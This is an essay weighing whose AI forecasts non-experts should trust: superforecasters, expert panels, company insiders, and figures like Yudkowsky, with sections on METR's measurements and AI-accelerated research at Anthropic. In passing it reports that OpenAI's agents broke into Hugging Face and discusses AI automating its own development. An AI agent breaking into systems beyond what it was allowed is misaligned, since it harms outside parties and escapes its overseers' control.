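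Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two groups. The median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but it did not beat assuming the trend would continue. A non-expert interested in the next two or three years should therefore probably look at a group's median and the current trend before consulting any single forecaster, however good that person's record.

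### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of questions that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The round defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote describes the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder to achieve.

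The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that agreement by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The panel gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance of its arrival by 2050 if it comes at all. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% in the later 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it still puts the panel's date well after the 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts survey, and even longer after the dates given by the heads of AI companies.

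Another weakness of the AGI question is that it depends on what panellists will say rather than on a direct measurement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticised an earlier question of this kind, which asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. An answer of 20% for rapid progress does not mean that rapid progress has a 20% chance. The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

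The panel's forecasts about METR's measurements are much easier to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

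On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and was only about 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with nearly eight months left. The experts' forecast would also be too low unless progress almost stopped.

Forecasts for eight-hour tasks were similarly cautious. The median expert expected an 80% success rate by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The length of task that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months when Hinton cited the trend in 2025. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by autumn 2027. Simple extrapolation matched or beat the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so although trends can slow down, anyone predicting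 a slowdown needs a specific reason.

Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on these questions. They expected both AGI and eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did, and their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 had risen about twice as much as the experts' since the previous summer. We would hope to see this from people who learn from mistakes, though the 2022 and 2026 groups may have contained different people. Anyone who still cites superforecasters as evidence that AI will develop slowly is relying on an old result.

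Individuals can keep scores too. In mid-January 2026, one forecaster published predictions about AI for the year, and by early March the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too cautious (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Another prediction, that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but closer examination made the result less clear. Readers can learn more from this than from most interviews with famous researchers, because the forecaster published the predictions in advance and then examined the failures in public.

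### From next year's elections to the end of the century

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on questions about world events that mostly closed within a year or two, and this may not qualify them to forecast human extinction by 2100. A forecaster who wants to know whether a president will lose an election can start from how often presidents in similar situations have lost. We have no past cases of a civilisation building machines more intelligent than itself, so the forecaster must choose a comparison, and the choice largely determines the answer. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will find none that killed everyone, whereas someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will be more worried.

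One of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament recalled that many others saw recent progress in AI as another episode of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. The comparison was sensible given AI's history, but it led them to give a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later. Their usual method failed because AI had stopped behaving as it had in the past, which is the possibility that matters most when forecasting unprecedented events.

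Tournament organisers have conceded much of this. Before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, which is a problem for all the experts as well as for tournament forecasters.

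Supporters of superforecasters can reply that nobody has a good record on questions like these. AI researchers have no record of correctly predicting the arrival of AGI either, and most have no scored record on anything. Superforecasters have at least shown that they can tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance on some subjects. Whether AI causes a catastrophe would also depend partly on how governments, armies and companies behaved, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

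This reply works quite well for AI's effects on politics and the economy over the next few years, but it is much weaker for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this directly with the tournament's data and found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. None was statistically significant. A non-expert who kept only the best forecasters would still have found both optimists and pessimists among them, whereas we might expect them to lean towards one view if skill at short-term forecasting carried over to long-term risks.

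This result does not prove that the skill fails to carry over. Participants differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, are a noisy way to rank them. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed about the next few years, so the short-term results were unlikely to show which group was right about the long term. But until there is better evidence, a scored record gives readers no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%.

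The 0.38% estimate may also be out of date. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Their low figure therefore rested partly on doubt that such systems would arrive in time to matter. By contrast, the institute's 2026 superforecasters think AGI will probably arrive this century, and their median date if it does is 2047. For anyone who wants to defer to superforecasters on extinction, a current estimate would be more relevant than the old one, but it would still be a careful guess.

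The questions due to close in 2030 will provide a better test. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on the speed of AI progress. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

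## The case for people inside the AI companies

Superforecasters and most academics see a new AI system only when a company releases it, and the same is true of Hinton now that he has left Google. People who work at the company may use it months earlier. They may also know how much computing power went into it, which experiments failed and what the next model can already do. If that knowledge matters enough, access to unreleased systems is itself a credential, and a junior engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may be a better guide to the next two years of AI than a Turing Award winner. But the companies pay these people, often partly in shares, which gives them reasons to exaggerate or play down what they see.

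### What insiders can measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that public benchmarks show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Later that year METR measured this speed-up at Anthropic, with the company's help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

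METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

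Outsiders could have worked out some of this. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already given a figure of 1.7, well inside METR's interval. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, made that reading much harder to defend. Outsiders also couldn't have ruled out that Anthropic had just increased its computing power faster than before. METR saw the figures and was confident this was not the cause.

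The result surprised some very well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR reported. This is good evidence that access helps, but it is only one case, and METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

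Working at an AI company isn't enough to make someone a good judge of its progress, because insiders' impressions are much less reliable than their measurements. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because the staff had put little effort into their answers and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If half of a company's work became 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the company would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has noticed this effect, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

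Readers can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the first also reflects Anthropic's financial interest.

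Outsiders' tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' abilities are getting harder to measure. If this continues, inside access will become a more valuable credential, and readers will have fewer ways to check what the people who have it say.

### Amodei's forecast about code

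Better information should produce better forecasts, and some insiders have made forecasts with dates. The best known is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 10 March 2025 he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months (by March 2026) (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced".

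On that reading, he was almost certainly wrong. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline. If a company that builds coding tools could report only "more than 80%" by then, AI is unlikely to have been writing 90% of the code for programmers everywhere the previous September.

If Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, the result is less clear. The company's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of its code, but their estimate includes scripts and experiments. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude, and some of the other lines came from automatic tools, not people. Neither figure shows the share in September 2025, so even on the reading that favours him, we can't confirm that his forecast came true on time.

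Amodei was right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change was much further off. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and how to design it, and Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is small for a forecast made in 2019 but large for a forecast of the next six months.

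In the same 2025 talk, Amodei was 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely. The stated probability makes this easier to score than most executives' predictions, although people may disagree about what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner. Anthropic has also predicted similarly powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for predicting anything at all.

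Other insiders have also predicted too early. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* graded that as mostly false. A few famous misses don't prove that insiders generally predict too early, but superforecasters and the three pioneers have mostly predicted too late. A reader could reasonably treat an AI company's date as close to the earliest plausible one.

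### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has a better forecasting record than most, but he earned the best part of it before he joined OpenAI. His 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. The praise should be discounted somewhat, because its author had just co-written a new scenario with Kokotajlo. Even so, the forecast was unusually good, and OpenAI didn't hire him until a year after he wrote it. He had no access to unreleased systems at the time, so such access can't be essential for good forecasting.

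Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 itself. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario.

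| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top company | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the authors found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a month in the scenario had taken about a month and a half in reality. At that pace, the scenario's final year, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

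The 65% depends on how one averages. The authors averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, would not dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They chose the least flattering figure, which is some evidence that they graded honestly. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the average leans on measures with little connection to what AI can do in the real world. One grade was low partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario, after a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. By the end of 2025, AI's help had reached about the level they had expected for the start of that year.

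METR's report on Anthropic then changed the authors' minds. In August 2026 their timelines had become only "slightly shorter". On 10 November they announced that an "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland moved his expected date for an AI that could outdo human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. If METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

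This change supports the case for insiders, because people who study AI progress full-time moved a forecast by three years mainly because they saw what was happening inside one company. But thezvi asks why they needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. The forecasters had a good reason to wait, since the companies had a stake in the answer and METR had much less of one. There is still reason to be wary of the new date, since a forecast that moved by three years after one report could easily move again.

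### How to discount for interest

When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, a reader who knows this should ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the reader's belief. In each row, the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, then hears one person warn about it.

| What the warning does for the speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Reader's new estimate |
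|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the speaker money | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Helps in some ways and hurts in others | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Pays whatever the facts are | 90% | 80% | 22% |

A statement against the speaker's interest carries the most weight because few people would make it if they didn't believe it. If the speaker benefits from a statement whether or not it is true, it carries almost no weight, even if the speaker is sincere. It is hard to tell which kind of statement people at AI companies are making.

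In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and said the world should have the option of a pause. Anthropic was then worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan 2026). In the same post, the company reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That figure may alarm legislators, but it may also attract investors, because it suggests that the company has a very productive tool. Anthropic's warning therefore probably belongs in the middle row, even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

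Alarm can also lead to regulation that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia asked why chief executives and people with PhDs were telling governments about the end of the world, and whether they wanted rules to "suffocate startups". According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, the interviewer asked whether he meant regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Huang said he didn't know. One test of the suspicion is which rules a company supports. Amodei says that Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws but would prefer one national standard to many state ones. Start-ups would probably find a single standard easier to follow too, so this preference is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to suffocate them.

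Companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI, especially if they sell chips. In April 2026 Huang criticised a forecast that AI would wipe out half of new graduates' jobs, and he later dismissed Hinton's warnings too. He didn't name the forecaster, but The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* identifies him as Amodei. Huang said such comments came from "people who are like me, CEOs", who "adopt a God complex" once they have the job and think they know everything. He has a point, because running an AI company doesn't make someone an expert on employment. Running a chip company doesn't either, and Huang made his own claim about employment in the same interview, saying that AI had created more than half a million jobs.

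Nvidia had also spent more than a year lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that limits on such sales were "quite essential", and these limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Each man's opinion on chip exports matches his company's interest, so a reader learns little from the fact that he holds it and has to judge his reasons instead. Their accusations about each other are no more helpful. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Amodei was already calling one of Huang's claims an "outrageous lie".

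### The employees' letter

Ordinary employees have less influence over regulation than their chief executives and less need to impress investors. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August.

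The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), makes this sound like a demand for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who thought the danger was small but worth preparing for could have signed.

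Employees who own shares could lose money if AI development slowed, so the letter is partly against its signers' financial interests. But it was fairly safe to sign. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI issued a statement of support, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two years earlier, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Speaking up took more courage then, so a warning from one of those employees deserved more weight than one signature in 2026. The 1,324 signatures also represent far fewer than 1,324 independent judgements, as with other open letters from AI researchers.

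Competition also makes the companies' behaviour hard to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the game theory problem in its title. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind and may make little difference to the danger. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei could therefore sincerely call for a slower pace in September while METR was finding that his own company had accelerated. But the condition also makes it easy for him to call for a slowdown, because he doesn't have to act on it until his competitors agree.

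A company that stops work without waiting for its competitors gives better evidence of what its leaders believe. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, which delays new products regardless of what other companies do. Even this isn't conclusive, because a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has reason to look careful whatever its leaders believe.

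A company can give outsiders access, so readers don't have to choose between insiders with an interest and outsiders without access. Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A non-expert should probably trust this kind of review more than the opinion of any chief executive or employee, even though METR needed Anthropic's invitation to do the work and Anthropic could decide how much of the evidence to publish.

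## The case for weighing the arguments yourself

The pioneers, the surveyed researchers, the superforecasters and the company insiders all have some claim to be believed about AI, but none has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive or what it will do. A non-expert might therefore decide to read the arguments and judge them directly.

Deferring to experts still requires judgement, because they disagree and the non-expert has to choose between them. *Why Should I Have Opinions About AI Timelines?*, a post published in March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, points out that no choice is neutral. Someone who follows superforecasters has decided that calibration matters most, while someone who follows the heads of AI companies has decided that inside information does. The author had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to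 each face of a die and planning a career around the roll.

Deference can also hide how few people have worked a view out for themselves. A newcomer who meets a hundred people expecting AGI by 2030 may never learn that only three of them did the calculations.

### Why modesty might be more accurate

The opposite view is epistemic modesty, which holds that people should adopt the consensus of those best qualified to judge. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who was then studying biological risks, argues for a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks a person's own impression of the arguments should count for no more than that of one other equally qualified person.

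Suppose Adam thinks a tree is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either, so he should settle on 60%. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because each is equally likely to be the one missing something. If Adam objects that he has also looked at the leaves, he is counting them twice, since his 80% already takes them into account.

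Lewis recommends moving almost all the way to the other person's view when that person knows much more, just as someone who owns a sundial but can see an atomic clock should read the clock.

He also warns against arguments that seem to settle a question at once. A student in a first economics course learns that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, but in one poll 38 leading American economists were about evenly split on whether it does. They presumably know the student's argument too. In AI, the usual example is the claim that people could always switch a dangerous system off. Hinton has certainly heard this, and a reader who finds it decisive should find out why he doesn't. The same advice applies to a reader who hears one frightening argument and concludes that LeCun must be a fool.

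The experts' lack of a track record on AGI doesn't defeat modesty either. If AI researchers forecast badly, they lose one advantage over a lay reader, but they still know far more about AI. Lewis says that anyone who wants to overrule the experts has to answer "How are you better?", and most lay readers have no good answer.

When experts disagree, he advises having little confidence in any answer. For AI, this would rule out being nearly certain either that it will kill everyone or that it won't. But a minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the danger is nearer 1% or 20%, and modesty is little help with that until someone decides whose estimates to include.

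### What modesty leaves to judgement

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, debated modesty with Lewis at a conference in San Francisco in 2018. Habryka agreed that other people's opinions are important evidence, but thought that people who followed Lewis's advice naively would get into trouble. They would have to decide who the experts were, and they might not notice when they had become the experts themselves. If everyone paid attention mainly to everyone else, they could also panic together, as people in crowds and markets do.

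Choosing the experts is the hardest of these problems for AI. Lewis conceded in the debate that people can adjust who counts as an expert until they get the answer they want. In his essay, he imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a far more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other. For AI, the results are mixed. Hinton and Bengio became more worried in 2023, but the AI experts and superforecasters who discussed extinction for months in 2022 barely changed each other's minds.

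Yudkowsky attacks modesty more directly in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that modest people throw away evidence about themselves. On his rough figures, a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming. If nobody may use evidence that a dreamer could also claim to have, each of us should conclude that we have a 33% chance of being asleep. Yudkowsky thinks modest people make the same mistake when they ignore someone's years of practice at avoiding biases because a crank might claim to have practised too.

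He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. Lewis answers that he gives God's existence a probability of about 10%. He discounts most believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and he gives more weight to groups he considers better informed, who tend to be atheists. This is consistent, but deciding how much to discount takes much of the personal judgement that modesty was meant to replace. Lewis admits that the procedure starts to resemble ordinary argument about the question itself.

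Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to abandon failing projects regardless of what they had already put into them. He wanted to write a careful lesson plan, and she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He and his colleagues spent two months on the plan, it failed, and he became much slower to disagree with her. Anyone choosing between them by reputation would have backed him. Non-experts can also keep track of who turned out to be right in past disagreements.

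The dream argument shows that people may use evidence of their own ability, but not that many people have such evidence about AI. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Forecasting tournaments provide some support for modesty, though even their median forecasts were too cautious about AI. Lewis says that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not, but he gives only his impression and no data.

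### How much to defer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's influence is a good test of these ideas, because he has no academic credentials and some people in AI safety trust him more than any professor. His institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of his exchanges with the economist Robin Hanson. The book introduces him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe for humanity. In 2022 he wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity".

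The essay frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) by examining Yudkowsky's earlier views. He chose examples that he thought too few people knew about.

| Date | What Yudkowsky thought | Garfinkel's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Technology for building things atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity | It didn't arrive |
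| 2001 | His small team would build AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| 2008 | A few people with little computing power would have a key insight and build an AI that soon took over the world | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | The arguments had important gaps and relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities |
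| 2016 | A theorem about rational choice helped to show that AI was dangerous | The theorem implies little about how AI will behave |

Only the 1999 and 2001 forecasts have clearly failed, and Garfinkel calls the others disputable. He later said that he might have dropped the 2016 example, because Yudkowsky's meaning could be read more favourably. As a sixth example, he wrote that Yudkowsky had never, as far as he knew, publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2003 work, but mainly because he had overlooked how hard it would be to make AI safe.

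Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called extremely high.

An obvious objection is that Garfinkel picked only failures. Anyone who had written about technology for more than 20 years would look bad in a list of their worst forecasts, and Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these. Garfinkel acknowledged that the examples were "cherry-picked" and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He defended using the 1999 forecast as evidence because it so closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one, in which a new technology is also about to kill everyone. He later accepted that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion.

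The objection is correct but limited. A reader can't learn from a list of failures how often Yudkowsky is wrong, or whether he is wrong more often than other people who worry about AI. But the list does show that he has been very confident of technological doom before and was mistaken. A reader who knew only that he had warned about AI long before it was fashionable should trust his 2022 forecast less after learning this.

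Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest reply in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. He argued that most people without a list of failures have never made a bold claim, and that for anyone who opens up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said he would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from giving reliable probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

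Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, explained why the size of the probability matters. If AI had a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity would make a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If AI's chance were 50%, preventing the pandemic would make a lasting difference in half of all futures, so the same work would be worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had heard only second-hand that Yudkowsky gave the 99.99% figure, and Yudkowsky may not have meant it literally.

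Ngo's method was to correct Yudkowsky's probabilities and then give them a share of the total. He supposed that Yudkowsky was 90% sure of the claims behind his research and that other safety researchers gave them 10%. If a reader halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, the result is:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The reader's estimate then doubles from 10% to about 20%, still far below 90%. This seems a reasonable way to treat an original thinker who is often too sure of himself, although the halving and the 30% are guesses. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but readers also have good reason, given Garfinkel's argument, not to adopt his probability as their own.

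### How one estimate comes to look like ten

Garfinkel worried about readers who trusted Yudkowsky and about those who trusted other people who had trusted him. Suppose one respected researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Nine colleagues have read the same arguments and would each say 2% on their own, but they adopt the researcher's figure out of respect. A newcomer who asks all ten will hear 20% ten times and won't know that nine of them found the arguments weak. If each had given their own estimate, the newcomer would have heard 20% once and 2% nine times, for an average of 3.8%.

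This can happen even when people only partly copy each other. In an example from Lewis, Adam again gives the oak 80%, and Beatrice, who would say 40% on her own, averages their views and announces 60%. Charlie, who would also say 40% on his own, averages that with the two figures he has heard and announces 60%. A fourth person who averages the three announced figures gets 67%, even though the three original judgements average 53% and two of the three people thought the tree probably wasn't an oak.

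In a comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader describes an unpublished simulation in which people take turns to guess a cow's weight. Each guess is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the mean of the earlier guesses. The more each person defers, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. If people count their own estimate and the earlier guesses equally, the first person's estimate makes up about 35% of the average of ten guesses, when it should make up 10%, and that average is only about as accurate as the average of six independent guesses. Yet everyone after the first person makes a better guess by deferring than they would have made alone.

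Lewis proposes that people keep two beliefs and say which one they are reporting. Their credence "by my lights" is what they think after weighing the arguments themselves. Their belief "all things considered" also allows for what other people think. Beatrice could say that to her the tree looks 40% likely to be an oak, but that she would bet at 60% because Adam disagrees. Charlie could then use her 40% without counting Adam's opinion twice. Lewis thinks the first figure is usually more useful to publish, while the second should guide a person's own decisions. Similarly, the economist Scott Sumner argues for his own theories, but says that if someone made him dictator he should follow the consensus of economists.

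This also answers the complaint that modest people never discover anything. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular idea while admitting that it will probably fail. But as Ngo pointed out, people who publish what they personally think will look more extreme and make more visible mistakes than those who publish a blend. If readers punish those mistakes, more people will publish blends, and the independent estimates will disappear.

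It is also hard to know what one would think without other people's influence. A contributor to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warns that someone who hears a date for AGI along with technical reasons may feel persuaded by the reasons when they are actually trusting the speaker. Writing down an estimate before looking at anyone else's helps, but most people have already heard Hinton's view by then.

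### When a fluent argument is wrong

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky supported the idea that a small team with the right insights could build a mind without much computing power by pointing out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Most lay readers would find this persuasive, since the fact is correct and the conclusion seems to follow. But Garfinkel replies that even if a short program could produce a system as capable as a person, computing power might still be the main obstacle to building it. Hanson had argued at the time that computing power and data mattered more than Yudkowsky thought, so someone who read both sides would have seen the better view. But they would also have seen Hanson praise Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end, and would have had no easy way to tell which of his opinions to accept.

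Forecasts told as stories are even harder to check. In Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted*, one speaker complains that a forecast written like a novel is difficult to evaluate because each event leads to the next. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of happening as told, though it may feel almost inevitable by the end. Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic too, because many different stories could end in the same catastrophe, and a low probability for one of them doesn't show that the catastrophe is unlikely.

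In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book against modesty, Yudkowsky warns that a careless person who looks for a reason to call the experts broken will always find one. A reader who dismisses company researchers as salesmen, academics as out of date and superforecasters as ignorant of AI may have a fair point about each group. But if the reader ends up trusting only their own opinion, they have probably held it to a lower standard.

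Lewis passes on a suggestion for anyone who thinks they have found an argument the experts missed. They should bet a sceptic that it will change the mind of an expert who reads it, with the loser paying for the expert's time. Few people will do this, but readers can ask themselves which way they would bet.

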